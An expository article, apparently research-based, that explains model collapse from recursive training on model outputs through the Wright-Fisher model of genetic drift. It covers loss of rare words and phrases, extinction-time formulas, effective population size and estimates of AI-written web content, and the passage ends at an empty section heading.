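# What population genetics predicts about knowledge loss when models train on model outputs

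## Recursive training and its genetic counterpart

A generative model is a program that estimates from examples how probable each possible text or image is, then produces new ones in roughly those proportions. The examples used to come almost entirely from people. Some now come from earlier models, because model output is cheap to produce and much of it ends up on the web, where developers collect training data. Training on this output can cause a decline called model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes common patterns taking up more and more of the output while rare and complex ones fade and the results start to look templated. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, whose experiments from 2023 onwards made the effect widely known, found that rare content disappears first.

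Model collapse differs from catastrophic forgetting, an older problem in which a network overwrites what it learned on one task while training on the next. In model collapse, the task stays the same, and the successor trains on the same kind of data as before, but generated by an earlier model.

Theorists usually study a simplified loop. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) describes it as two alternating steps: fit a model to a dataset of n samples, then draw n new samples from the fitted model. The new samples become the whole dataset for the next model. Each pass through the loop is called a generation, and discarding all earlier data is called replacement. Replacement is harsher than the rule a careful developer would follow, since no human-made data enters after the start, but it ensures that anything lost is lost because of the copying.

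### The Wright-Fisher model

Population genetics has had a model of this loop since the 1930s, when Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright introduced it independently (Blythe and McKane, *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics*, 2007). A gene can come in several variants, called alleles. In any finite population, some individuals leave more offspring than others by chance, so allele frequencies change randomly from one generation to the next even when no allele is better than another. Geneticists call this drift. In the Wright-Fisher model of drift, each gene copy in the new generation duplicates a randomly chosen gene copy from the old one, and then the entire old generation dies.

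Suppose an urn holds six red balls, three blue and one green. We draw a ball, record its colour and put it back, ten times in all. We then replace the urn with a new one holding ten balls in the recorded colours. Each ball is equally likely to be drawn, so the new urn holds one green ball on average. But the chance that all ten draws miss the green ball is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance of losing every blue ball is about 3%, and the chance of losing every red ball is roughly one in ten thousand.

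Suppose the list comes out as seven red and three blue. No later draw can bring green back. The shares of red and blue keep changing at random until an urn holds a single colour, a state geneticists call fixation, and after that nothing changes. Each colour's chance of being the last one left equals its share of the first urn, which is 60% for red, 30% for blue and 10% for green, so green does sometimes take over. Drift favours no colour, and rare colours are more likely to disappear only because they start so close to zero.

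The simplest possible language model counts the words in its training set and emits each word with the frequency it counted. Sampling from this model is the same as drawing balls from the urn with replacement, with the training set as the urn and words as the colours. Suresh and colleagues express this as a repeated binomial draw. If a word has frequency p in the current model, its count in the next dataset is the number of successes in n independent tries, each with chance p.

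The full set of correspondences is longer, because geneticists have spent most of a century adding other forces to the lottery.

| Population genetics | Recursive training |
|---|---|
| Gene copy | One sample in the training set |
| Allele | Item: one unit of knowledge that a model can keep or lose |
| Allele frequency, p | The chance that one random sample is that item |
| Generation | One round of sampling from a model and training its successor on the sample |
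| Population size | n, the number of model-made samples on which each generation trains |
| Drift | Random change in item frequencies that comes only from finite sampling |
| Loss and fixation | An item's frequency reaches zero, or one |
| Heterozygosity, H | The chance that two random samples are different items |
| Allelic richness | The number of distinct items still present |
| Effective population size | The size of an ideal Wright-Fisher population that would drift as fast as the real one |
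| Bottleneck | One or a few generations with an unusually small sample |
| Selection | Any rule that makes some items likelier than others to reach the next generation, such as a filter or a low sampling temperature |
| Mutation | Copying that produces an item other than the one copied, including model errors |
| Immigration, m | The number of fresh human-made samples that each generation's training set receives |
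| Population structure | Separate lineages of models, with more or less exchange between them |
| Recombination | Merging two trained models into one |

A training sample corresponds to one copy of a gene rather than to an animal. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, so a population of N animals holds 2N copies, and the 2N in genetics formulas corresponds to the n in formulas about training.

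### Who found the correspondence

The idea predates concern about AI-written text. In *Words as alleles* (2010), Reali and Griffiths proved that when Bayesian learners pass the frequencies of linguistic variants down a chain, the process is equivalent to the Wright-Fisher model. This gave linguists a baseline for how language changes without selection. In *Structural Drift* (2010; journal version 2012), Crutchfield and Whalen extended drift to chains of learners who attend to the order of the samples as well as their counts, as players do in the children's game Telephone.

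The comparison reappeared in several papers on generative models between 2024 and 2026. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, applied it to image generators and added selection on continuous traits, the genetics breeders use for height or milk yield. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, derived a formula for the time until the first item vanishes, which takes little computation even when there are many items. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proved the identity for single words in a public body of text and separated the effect of drift from that of what people and platforms choose to publish. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, added immigration and the merging of models, and measured how far trained networks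 deviate from the exact process.

Gilestro regards the four works from Crutchfield and Whalen to Riis as independent discoveries of the same thing. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but it is weaker support than it looks because all four start from a learner that resamples its teacher's output, and that assumption makes the Wright-Fisher model hard to avoid. How well the assumption describes a real network remains open.

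### Where the match is exact

The identity requires discrete items, samples that are independent of one another, a learner that gives every item exactly the frequency it observed (zero for anything it did not see), and new samples that replace the old dataset entirely. Under those conditions the two processes differ only in terminology, and Riis states this result as a theorem. If only part of the dataset is replaced in each generation, a word's expected frequency still stays the same but the random fluctuations shrink, so the process moves more slowly towards the same end.

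A learner can depart from pure copying in a way that the theory still handles exactly, and this was Reali and Griffiths' case. Their learners start with a prior, a set of expectations about how variable language is. Blythe (2011), in *Neutral Evolution*, lays out the steps. Suppose a word has two variants, and a learner hears n tokens, c of them the first variant. The learner combines the prior with this evidence and uses the average of the resulting beliefs. With the symmetric prior that Reali and Griffiths chose, the learner's own frequency for the first variant becomes

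(c + γ) / (n + 2γ),

where γ measures how strongly the prior holds out for both variants. As γ shrinks to zero this becomes c/n, plain copying. With γ = 1 and ten tokens, a variant that the learner never heard still gets 1/12, or about 8%. In the urn, green can come back. Geneticists would call that mutation at a constant rate, and the Wright-Fisher model with mutation is as old and as well understood as the one without. Blythe cautions that the exact mapping depends on the form of the prior, on the learner using the average of its beliefs, and on each learner taking a single batch of data from a single teacher, although other combinations may well lead to similar equations.

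### Where it is an approximation

Training a neural network adjusts a large set of shared weights rather than a table of counts, so what the network learns about one input changes its behaviour on similar ones, and it gives some probability to things it has never seen. Gilestro put several small networks through the generational loop, starting from a known true distribution. Two sequence generators smoothed the distribution by spreading probability onto unseen items, and they collapsed more slowly than the Wright-Fisher model predicts. An image autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them, sharpened the distribution by concentrating on its most common outputs, and it collapsed faster than predicted. Adding one adjustable number to the model's copying step reproduced either behaviour, using a mutation rate for smoothing or a temperature for sharpening. Wright-Fisher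 plus a correction therefore seems a fair description of these networks, but the size and sign of the correction have to be measured because the genetic theory does not predict them.

Benati and colleagues found a case in which their drift formula needed no correction. They trained a small network to predict the next step of a random process with 30 possible states, repeatedly retrained it on its own predictions, and recorded when the first state disappeared for good. Over 100 repetitions, which took 31,054 training runs, the distribution of these times was statistically indistinguishable from the one the formula predicts. The test was close to the most favorable one possible, because with 30 states and 100,000 samples per generation, even a mediocre learner can match the observed frequencies well. They leave large language models to future work.

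The case is more indirect for those models. Riis works with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it by looking up counts, and does not claim that transformers, the networks behind current chatbots, behave like them. The connection is an argument that learning to predict the next word pulls any model towards the word frequencies in its training text, as far as its architecture allows, so the model tends to lose what the text has lost. This is a good reason to expect the same direction of change in a transformer, but it gives no estimate of how much extra noise, smoothing or sharpening the transformer adds at each step.

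### What can count as an item

The exact theory requires each sample to be one item and no other. The frequencies then add up to one, so the items behave like alleles of a single gene, but with thousands of variants where a geneticist might see five or fifty. Words fit this scheme best because they are discrete and easy to count, and because a copying learner permanently loses any word missing from its sample.

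Phrases are lost more easily than single words, because all of a phrase's words must survive and appear again in the right order. Riis fitted a three-word model to the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle and ran it for twelve generations under full replacement. About 47% of the distinct words survived, against 21% of the distinct three-word sequences. When a sequence was missing, the model fell back on shorter contexts, so its output stayed fluent but became more generic. Structure can also protect against loss. Crutchfield and Whalen describe a source that strictly alternates between 0 and 1. A learner recovers that rule from any sufficiently long sample, so the chain stops changing and keeps both symbols.

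Gilestro allows an item to stand for a fact or a capability, but facts are hard to count because they have no fixed wording. A minor composer's year of birth might appear in twenty different sentences, and its frequency is the sum over all of them, so it can outlast any one phrasing. A fact is also a link between words, and the link can be lost while every word in it survives. A model might still produce the name and the year without ever putting them together. If it smooths, it would probably give some other year instead of none. Counting surviving facts therefore means asking questions and grading the answers, and the count will depend somewhat on how the questions are worded.

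Images are hard to count as items because almost no two are identical. Yoon and colleagues point out that even a 512-by-512-pixel picture has so many possible colour combinations that no output is strictly lost, because a model can always produce a combination it has not seen. One option is to track continuous quantities instead of items. Suresh and colleagues prove that in the simplest model of this kind, a bell curve refitted each generation to its own samples, the spread shrinks to zero while the centre settles at an arbitrary value. The other option is to sort images into kinds and treat each kind as an item, as Gilestro does with handwritten digits. A kind of image can dwindle for a long time without reaching zero, and the number of kinds lost depends partly on how finely the researcher divided them.

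### Heterozygosity and richness

"Diversity" has two meanings in genetics, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same population. Heterozygosity is the chance that two random samples differ:

H = 1 − Σp²,

where the sum runs over all items. For the first urn it is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. Richness is simply the number of different items, here three. Greenbaum, Templeton and colleagues (2014), in *Allelic Richness following Population Founding Events*, stress that richness registers only whether an allele is present, while heterozygosity depends heavily on the frequencies. Squaring a small p makes it tiny, so rare items hardly enter H at all.

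Losing rare items can greatly reduce richness while barely changing H. In a hypothetical training set, 100 common items share 99.9% of the samples equally, and 1,000 rare items each have a frequency of one in a million. Deleting every rare item and dividing their share equally among the common ones lowers H from 0.99002 to 0.99000 and richness from 1,100 to 100.

A real population can lose most of its alleles while keeping most of its heterozygosity. *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* (Allendorf, Hössjer and Ryman, 2024) gives the example of a disease-resistance gene in Magellanic penguins, for which an earlier survey had found 45 alleles in 50 breeding pairs. If two birds chosen at random founded a new population, they would carry 75% of the original heterozygosity on average, but at most four of the 45 alleles. The gap widens with the number of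 alleles, so it is a bigger problem when the theory is applied to language, where the counterpart of a gene has tens of thousands of alleles.

Biologists keep both measures because heterozygosity predicts how fast a population can respond to selection now, while the alleles still present limit how far it can eventually go. Allendorf and colleagues imagine captive birds in which an allele for unusually good flight endurance has a frequency of 1%. The allele contributes almost nothing in the first few generations after release, but if it is lost, the population can never reach the endurance it would have allowed.

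Studies of model collapse report different measures. Gilestro's main results for the exact model concern heterozygosity, Riis measures richness by counting surviving words and sequences, and Benati and colleagues time the first loss of any item, which is the first drop in richness. Results about heterozygosity do not carry over to richness, or the reverse, and richness is the more useful measure for rare knowledge. However, richness can be misleading for networks that smooth, because they can leave a small probability on every item, which keeps the count high even when the proportions are badly wrong.

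### How much of the web is model-made

These effects would matter little if new training data contained only a trace of model output. In the August 2026 Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran a detector over 10,000 English-language webpages from a July 2026 snapshot. About 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, the figure was 35%. In samples from 2026, roughly one in ten .com pages showed such signs, compared with about one in a hundred pages on .edu and .gov domains.

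The detector flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT as AI-written, though nearly all of those pages were presumably human work, so the 10% may be slightly high. Pew Research Center also compared it with a commercial detector from the same company on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed in 96% of cases. Most pages are plainly human, so high agreement is expected even by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61. The overall shares from the two detectors were still reasonably close, and those matter more here than the classification of any single page.

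The 35% estimate is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a machine-readable date. It therefore rests on at most about 1,500 pages of the July sample, which are not a random subset of the web. Dolezal and colleagues also found 35% for newly published websites, using Internet Archive data and a different method, which makes the figure more credible. Neither figure is a share of training data, since developers filter what they collect and use sources that a public crawl misses, such as paywalled pages. New pages also join older ones on the web rather than replacing them. Nine in ten pages in the July snapshot showed no significant sign of AI authorship, and many of those were older than ChatGPT.

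## How finite sampling removes rare items

The theory gives a complete solution for full replacement, because everything in that case follows from the binomial draw that determines an item's count in the next dataset.

For an item with frequency p, the average count is np, so the average new frequency is p, the same as before. The variance of the count is np(1 − p), and dividing by n² gives the variance of the new frequency:

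p(1 − p)/n.

The square root of this is the typical size of one generation's change. With n = 10,000, an item with 100 copies typically gains or loses about ten of them, a tenth of its frequency. An item with one copy typically gains or loses one, which is all it has. To disappear in a single generation, an item must miss on all n tries, and the chance of that is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np),

where the approximation holds for small p. The risk therefore depends on np, the number of copies the item can expect in the next dataset. It is 37% for one expected copy, 14% for two, 0.7% for five and about one in 22,000 for ten.

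### Why an item can vanish when nothing pushes it down

The drift theorem in Riis states that a rare word almost certainly disappears even though its expected frequency never changes. Both are true because the expectation averages over all possible runs of the loop. Suppose we run the loop many times from a large corpus in which some word occurs once. After ten generations, about 84% of the runs have lost the word. Its average count over all the runs is still one, so the 16% that still have the word must average a little over six copies each.

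As in the urn, loss (a frequency of zero) and fixation (a frequency of one) are both permanent. At any frequency in between, the variance is positive, so the frequency keeps changing until it reaches zero or one.

The constant average also explains why an item's chance of eventually making up the whole dataset equals its starting share. At the end of the chain, the word's frequency is one with some probability P and zero otherwise, so its average final frequency is P. The average stays at its starting value p, so P = p. Tracing ancestry gives the same result. After enough generations, every sample in the dataset descends from a single sample in the first one, and each of the n original samples had the same chance of being that ancestor. A word that held k of them therefore has a k/n chance of making up the whole dataset. A word that occurs once in a million-word corpus has a one-in-a-million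 chance of becoming the entire corpus and otherwise disappears.

### Heterozygosity falls slowly

The variance formula also shows how fast heterozygosity H declines. H is 1 − Σp², so we need the average of each squared frequency after one generation. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which here gives p² + p(1 − p)/n. Summing over all items, the total of the squares rises on average by H/n, so H falls by the same amount. Each generation multiplies expected heterozygosity by (1 − 1/n), and after t generations it is

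H₀(1 − 1/n)ᵗ.

The factor arises because two random draws from the new dataset have a 1/n chance of picking the same sample, in which case they cannot differ. Otherwise, they pick two independent samples from the old model, which differ with probability H. In the ten-ball urn, H falls from 0.54 to an expected 0.49 after one round and 0.19 after ten.

Heterozygosity (H) takes about 0.69n generations to halve, where n is the number of samples per generation. With a million samples, that is roughly 690,000 generations, while more than a third of the words that occur once disappear in the first generation. A measure based on H would therefore barely change while most of the rare vocabulary vanishes. An earlier bound by Seddik and colleagues, which also contains the factor (1 − 1/n)ᵗ, has the same limitation. Suresh and colleagues point out that it guarantees only total collapse, after on the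 order of n generations, and does not describe the loss of individual words before then.

### How long a rare item lasts

A single copy of an item in a large dataset leaves a random number of copies in the next dataset, with an average of one. It leaves none 37% of the time, one 37% of the time, and two or more the remaining 26%. While the item is rare, its copies hardly compete, so each starts a line of descent that grows or dies out separately, and the item disappears when the last line ends.

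Let e^(−g(t)) be the chance that a line starting from one copy has ended by generation t. For this to happen, every copy it leaves in the first generation must have a line that ends within the remaining t − 1 generations. Averaging over the possible numbers of copies gives a rule for g:

g(1) = 1, and g(t) = 1 − e^(−g(t − 1)).

An item that starts with np copies has np lines, all of which must end, so its chance of having disappeared by generation t is

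exp(−np·g(t)).

Suresh and colleagues derived this expression differently. They proved that it is exact when the size of each dataset follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. When the size is fixed at n, the true chance of loss is at most the value of this expression and, for sufficiently rare items, at least half of it. In their simulations, the expression nearly matches the true chance.

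They also show that g(t) always lies between 1/t and 3/t, so the time it takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to the word's count in the original corpus. They conclude that if language models come close to ideal copying, relatively frequent words and phrases may last for a very large number of generations. By the same proportionality, a fact that appears in only three documents would tend to disappear much sooner.

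### The first-extinction law

Benati and colleagues reached a simpler formula by treating time as continuous. For a rare item, p(1 − p) is nearly p, so its frequency makes a random walk whose variance grows by p/n per generation and which stops at zero. William Feller solved walks of this kind in 1951, and from the solution Benati and colleagues obtain the chance that the item has disappeared by generation t:

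exp(−2np/t).

The rule for g leads to the same formula. When g is small, 1 − e^(−g) is close to g − g²/2, so g shrinks by about g²/2 per generation. The smooth curve that shrinks at this rate is 2/t, and substituting it for g(t) gives the formula. The formula is reliable only after several generations, when g is small. The table compares results from the rule and the formula for an item that starts with one copy in a large dataset (np = 1).

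| Generation | Chance of loss, exact for large n | Chance of loss, exp(−2np/t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 14% |
| 2 | 53% | 37% |
| 5 | 73% | 67% |
| 10 | 84% | 82% |
| 20 | 91% | 90% |

The continuous version badly underestimates the chance of loss in the first generation, when a real dataset can lose a single-copy item in one jump. From about the tenth generation onwards, it is accurate enough for most purposes. For items with more copies, the chance of loss reaches one half after about 2.9np generations, which is 29 generations for a word with ten copies and 2,900 for a word with a thousand. The formula also fails in the long run. Replacing p(1 − p) with p removes the ceiling on an item's frequency, so the formula predicts that every item eventually disappears, when in fact one item must end up making up the whole dataset.

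The name of the law comes from a question about the whole collection: when does the first item disappear? If the items moved independently, the chance that all of them survive to generation t would be the product of their separate chances of surviving,

∏(1 − exp(−2npᵢ/t)),

where pᵢ is the starting frequency of item i. The items are not really independent, because frequencies sum to one and any gain comes at the expense of something else. Even so, Benati and colleagues prove that the average time to the first loss comes out the same as in an older formula, by Baxter and colleagues, that takes the dependence into account. The older formula sums over every possible subset of items, which means about a billion terms for 30 items, while the new one needs 30 factors.

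The average time to the first loss is proportional to n, but it falls quickly as the number of items grows. With equal starting frequencies, it is about 0.58n generations for three items and 0.018n for thirty. Unequal frequencies shorten it further, since the rarest item is likely to go first. In one simulation with 100 items and a million samples per generation, the first loss came after an average of 45.6 generations, close to the predicted 46.4. The large sample did little to protect an item that started with only a handful of those samples.

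In Benati and colleagues' test on a small trained network with 30 states and 100,000 samples, a state first disappeared after an average of 310.5 rounds across 100 runs. With 30 equally common states, the first loss would have taken about 1,800 rounds, so most of the difference is due to the uneven starting frequencies. The observed and predicted cumulative distributions of the waiting time never differed by more than 0.06. With 50,000 and 20,000 samples, the maximum gaps were 0.09 and 0.10.

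With 100 runs, chance alone would produce gaps of this size, so the data are consistent with the law. They would also be consistent with a slightly different law, because a statistical test on so few runs detects only gaps well above 0.1. Benati and colleagues conclude that sampling noise governs the first loss regardless of the model's architecture. Their experiment used only one architecture, which is too few to support that conclusion, and Gilestro's networks departed from pure drift in both directions.

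### Predictions for whole vocabularies

Adding up every word's chance of survival predicts richness, the number of distinct words left in a corpus. Suresh and colleagues compared this prediction with simulations on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using models that generated a million words or other tokens per generation, each based on up to 15 preceding tokens. The derivation assumes that tokens are drawn independently, which is clearly untrue of running text. The surviving share of the vocabulary still stayed within the predicted bounds for all the models over ten generations.

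Le (2026) made a stricter comparison in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*. Le trained three-word models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*, using 30,000 tokens per generation, and counted how many words outside the 1,000 most common were still present. Le predicted these counts without the model, by drawing tokens at random in proportion to the previous corpus's word counts, and fitted nothing to the results. After twelve generations of full replacement, 20% of the rare words remained for Darwin and 18% for Melville, both as predicted. Across all generations, including runs with some human text added, the prediction's largest error was under three percentage points. Sampling therefore explains almost all the loss of rare words in a model of this kind.

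Neural networks followed the drift prediction less closely. A small transformer that wrote one character at a time kept only 4% of its rare words after six generations, because it misspelled most of them in the first generation. Le also used OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights that was already trained on a large body of text. Each generation started from the original pretrained weights and then trained on 4,000 short blocks of the previous generation's output. The first copy kept 75% of the rare words, slightly less than the 78% that drift predicts. By the tenth generation, the model still had 59%, while drift alone would have left 33%.

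Some source outside the recycled text must have been putting rare words back. Le suggests it was the pretrained weights, which every generation received fresh. This is plausible, and it means the experiment was not a closed loop. The words in those weights came from people, so the result is weak evidence that large networks resist drift by themselves.

### Bell curves: a shrinking spread and a wandering centre

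For quantities such as length or brightness, the equivalent of the urn is a bell curve refitted each generation to samples drawn from the previous generation's curve. Yoon and colleagues describe this as the continuous variant of the Wright-Fisher process. The estimates of the mean and variance contain sampling error, which carries over to the next generation.

The mean is simpler to analyse if the variance is known and fixed. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) treat this case as a random walk in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*. With a true variance of one, each generation adds 1/n to the variance of the estimated mean, so after t generations the estimate is typically off by √(t/n). With 100 samples per generation, it is typically about one standard deviation from the true mean after 100 generations.

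Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that, with the usual correction for small samples, averages exactly one. The variance still goes to zero, because multiplicative changes do not cancel out as additive ones do. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the starting value. For large n, the variance in a typical chain shrinks roughly as e^(−t/n). With n = 100, half of all chains have less than a tenth of their original standard deviation after about 460 generations.

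Suresh and colleagues proved a guarantee that covers more than the typical chain. If σ₀ is the original standard deviation, the chance that the standard deviation at generation t still exceeds some small value ε is at most

(σ₀/ε)·exp(−t/(4n − 1)).

For n = 100, this ensures that 95% of chains have fallen below a tenth of the original spread by about generation 2,100. The true time is shorter, and the paper leaves the exact rate as an open problem. It concludes that, as with words, the time to collapse grows in proportion to n.

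Average error can be a misleading measure of this loss. Xu and colleagues show that, for a distribution with a known mean, the expected squared error of the estimated variance grows without limit, in proportion to (1 + 2/n)ᵗ − 1 after t generations of n samples each. Yet the probability that the variance is below any given positive threshold approaches 1. The average is large because the variance grows very large in a few chains. They argue that expected error is therefore not always a good way to define model collapse. This seems right, since a developer trains one chain and will almost certainly see the variance shrink toward zero.

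If the learner leaves out the small-sample correction and divides by n, the parallel with the urn becomes exact. Expected variance then falls by a factor of (1 − 1/n) per generation, just as heterozygosity does. The resemblance is no accident: variance is half the average squared difference between two random samples, and heterozygosity is the chance that two random samples differ. As the spread shrinks, the steps of the mean shrink too, and it comes to rest. Adding up the variances of all its steps gives

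(σ₀²/n)·[1 + (1 − 1/n) + (1 − 1/n)² + …] = σ₀².

The final centre therefore has the same average and variance as a single draw from the original curve. Similarly, each colour's chance of taking over the urn equals its chance of being picked on the first draw.

*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proves that the wandering mean and the shrinking variance, whose relative importance researchers had disputed, contribute equally to the total loss of information. A learner that must estimate both the mean and the variance therefore loses information twice as fast as one that already knows the variance.

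The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, gives a rough check. If the original variance is one and the curve has changed only slightly, the divergence is about half the squared shift in the mean plus a quarter of the squared change in the variance. After t generations, with t much smaller than n, these squares average t/n and 2t/n, so each term comes to t/(2n). This equal split is easy to overlook in practice because a shifted mean shows up in any comparison of averages, while a narrower spread can leave every individual output looking normal.

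The paper also proves that no estimation method can fundamentally improve on this rate, so a better learner cannot prevent the collapse without outside data. Even a little outside data may matter. *A Theoretical Basis for Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Borkar, 2025) shows that the long-run behaviour is different once any outside source contributes samples, however few.

Real collections of images have several clusters. Suresh and colleagues study the simplest such case, a mixture of two equal bell curves centred at −μ and +μ. They prove, for a close approximation to the best-fitting learner, that both curves narrow towards spikes at about the same rate as a single curve. A generator in that state would still produce both kinds of image, but with hardly any variation within each. Neither kind can die out, because the model fixes each kind's share at one half. If the learner also had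 to estimate the shares, they would drift like the colours in the urn.

### Long phrases go before single words

A phrase can never be more frequent than its rarest word, and it is usually much less frequent. Suppose a word occurs 20 times in a large corpus, each time in a different three-word phrase. If we treat words and phrases as independently sampled items, the word has about a 3% chance of disappearing within ten generations. Each phrase occurs only once and has an 84% chance of disappearing, so the model will probably keep the word but lose about 17 of the 20 phrases.

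Words in running text are not independent draws, so Riis proves a weaker result that does not assume independence. If a phrase has long-run frequency f in a model's output, a generated text of M words contains it at most fM times on average. The chance that it is missing is at least 1 − fM. A phrase with an expected count of 0.3 is therefore absent at least 70% of the time.

Whether the phrase can return depends on which part of it has disappeared. If the first two words still occur together but are never followed by the original third word, the retrained model gives that continuation a probability of zero, and the phrase cannot return while the pair survives. If the pair itself has disappeared, the model falls back on a shorter context and may recreate the phrase by chance.

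As expected, a larger share of words than of three-word sequences survived in the experiments. Besides the Conan Doyle run, Riis ran the loop for twelve generations on texts by Jane Austen and Charles Darwin. In the Austen corpus, 45% of the distinct words survived full replacement, compared with 17% of the three-word sequences. The figures for Darwin were 41% and 16.5%.

Riis also ran versions that replaced only half of the corpus in each generation. The theorem assumes that a new random half is replaced each time. The variance per generation is then three quarters of its value under full replacement, and a word with one copy has about a 17% chance of lasting twelve generations instead of 14%, so vocabulary should shrink almost as fast. In the runs, however, 81% to 84% of the words survived. Perhaps the program kept the same stretch of text from one generation to the next, in which case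 part of the original could not be lost.

The second half of Riis's theorem removes sampling noise by letting the amount of generated text grow without limit. Nothing then disappears by chance, and a model can reproduce its own statistics indefinitely. For texts made of the symbols 0 and 1, with a model that looks back one symbol, the only condition is that the pairs 01 and 10 are equally common. Any long text meets this condition, because every switch from 0 to 1 requires a switch back before the next one. The possible pair frequencies form a triangle whose corners are the all-0 text, the all-1 text and strict alternation. Inside the triangle, a finite sample moves the model slightly in a random direction, while an unlimited sample leaves it in place. Riis expects this drift to end in the all-0 or all-1 text. Strict alternation also reproduces itself, as in Crutchfield and Whalen's example,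 but a single error restarts the drift.

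## Effective population size and bottlenecks

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that drift may be too slow to matter in corpora as big as those behind large models. Using the same discrete model, they calculate that the expected number of generations before a single item makes up the whole dataset is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the starting distribution. Entropy is high when many items have similar frequencies. Public human text totals on the order of a quadrillion tokens, and they argue that at that size developers could train trillions of models before anyone saw collapse begin.

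The entropy factor is right for two items but too large for many. According to a formula by Kimura and Ohta, an item with starting share p that eventually takes over needs −2n((1 − p)/p)·ln(1 − p) generations on average to do so. *Species diversity in a metacommunity with patches connected by periodic coalescence* (2019) checks the theory for two equally common items and 128 samples: 10,000 simulated runs took 175 generations on average, and the prediction is 177. Weighting each item's time by its chance p of taking over gives the average over all outcomes:

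−2n·Σ(1 − pᵢ)·ln(1 − pᵢ).

For two items, this is exactly 2n times the entropy. As the number of items grows, it levels off at 2n while the entropy keeps rising, so for 1,000 equally common items, multiplying the entropy by 2n gives a figure about seven times too high. Correcting for this does not weaken the objection much, since 2n is still two quadrillion generations.

Most rare items disappear early, long before total collapse. An item's risk depends on its expected number of copies, np, where n is the number of samples and p is the item's frequency. A fact with three copies therefore has about even odds of disappearing within seven generations of full replacement, whether the dataset holds a million samples or a quadrillion. A larger dataset protects a fact whose frequency stays the same, because the fact then has more copies, but larger collections of text also contain more facts that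 occur only once or twice.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept much of this. They found eight different definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, one of which is the disappearance of rare data. They expect models to lose some rare data, but consider it unclear how much and how fast. They also simulate how entropy declines as a guide to losses before total collapse, but entropy is not very sensitive to rare items either. In the earlier hypothetical training set, with 100 common items and 1,000 items at one in a million, deleting every rare item lowers the entropy by only 0.2%.

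### Unequal copying

The objection also treats every token as an independent draw. The n in the drift formulas counts independent draws that all have the same chance of leaving copies, and a real dataset can contain far fewer of these than it has tokens. Geneticists account for this with effective population size, the size of an ideal Wright-Fisher population that would drift as fast as the real one.

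Suppose the dataset keeps the same size, so that each of its n samples leaves one copy on average in the next dataset, and let V be the variance of that number. Two random members of the new dataset then have a V/(n − 1) chance of being copies of the same old sample. In the ideal model the chance is 1/n, so the effective size is

nₑ = (n − 1)/V ≈ n/V.

*Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) applies this formula to habits and skills that people copy from one another. When every sample is equally likely to be copied, V is almost exactly 1 and nₑ equals n. When most copies come from a few samples, V is large and nₑ is small.

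*The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* gives hypothetical examples in which ten parents have 75 offspring in total. If three parents have 25 offspring each and the rest have none, the effective size is 3.1. If one parent has 50 and another has 25, it is 1.8. If half the parents have ten offspring each and half have five, it is 10.1, slightly more than the number of parents, because these family sizes are more even than chance alone would make them. Conservation breeders try to equalise family sizes because this raises the effective size.

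Model outputs probably leave very unequal numbers of copies. Most are read once and never enter a training set, while websites repost others many times. Deffner and colleagues analyse a simple version in which the next generation can copy only R of the n individuals. The effective population size is then R, and the results of their simulations with 1,000 individuals match this. If every copy in a billion-sample dataset came from a random 1% of the previous outputs, the dataset would drift as fast as one with ten million samples. The formula assumes that outputs are copied at random. If they are copied because of their content, the result is selection, which pushes frequencies in a consistent direction.

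In nature, a population's effective size can be far smaller than its actual size. A review of more than 200 species, cited by Allendorf and colleagues, found that the median ratio of effective to actual size was about 0.3 in species other than marine fishes. In marine fishes it was less than 0.0003, so a population of a billion fish might undergo as much genetic drift as an ideal population of fewer than 300,000.

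### Correlated outputs

Outputs can also be correlated because they come from the same prompt. Suppose a developer generates n outputs in groups of k, one group per prompt. Let r be the chance that two outputs in a group repeat a single underlying draw instead of being independent. Each output then shares its draw with an average of (k − 1)r others, which multiplies the variance of an item's frequency by 1 + (k − 1)r. The effective size becomes

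nₑ = n/(1 + (k − 1)r).

With a billion outputs in groups of 1,000 and a correlation of 0.9, the divisor is about 900 and the effective size is about 1.1 million, barely more than the one million prompts. Weak correlations also matter when groups are large. At r = 0.01, the same billion outputs have an effective size of about 91 million.

The formula also implies that generating more outputs from the same G prompts cannot raise the effective size above G/r. A thousand prompts with a correlation of 0.1 give at most 10,000 effective samples, even if the model writes a million answers to each.

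A developer could estimate r by sampling outputs. If two outputs from the same prompt contain the same item with probability f, and two from different prompts do so with probability F, then r = (f − F)/(1 − F). For example, f = 0.55 and F = 0.10 give r = 0.5. This estimate assumes that the prompts are a random sample from a larger collection. If the same prompts recur in every generation and each one determines its answer, as a question about the capital of Peru does, the answers will agree without any drift.

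### The limits of a single effective size

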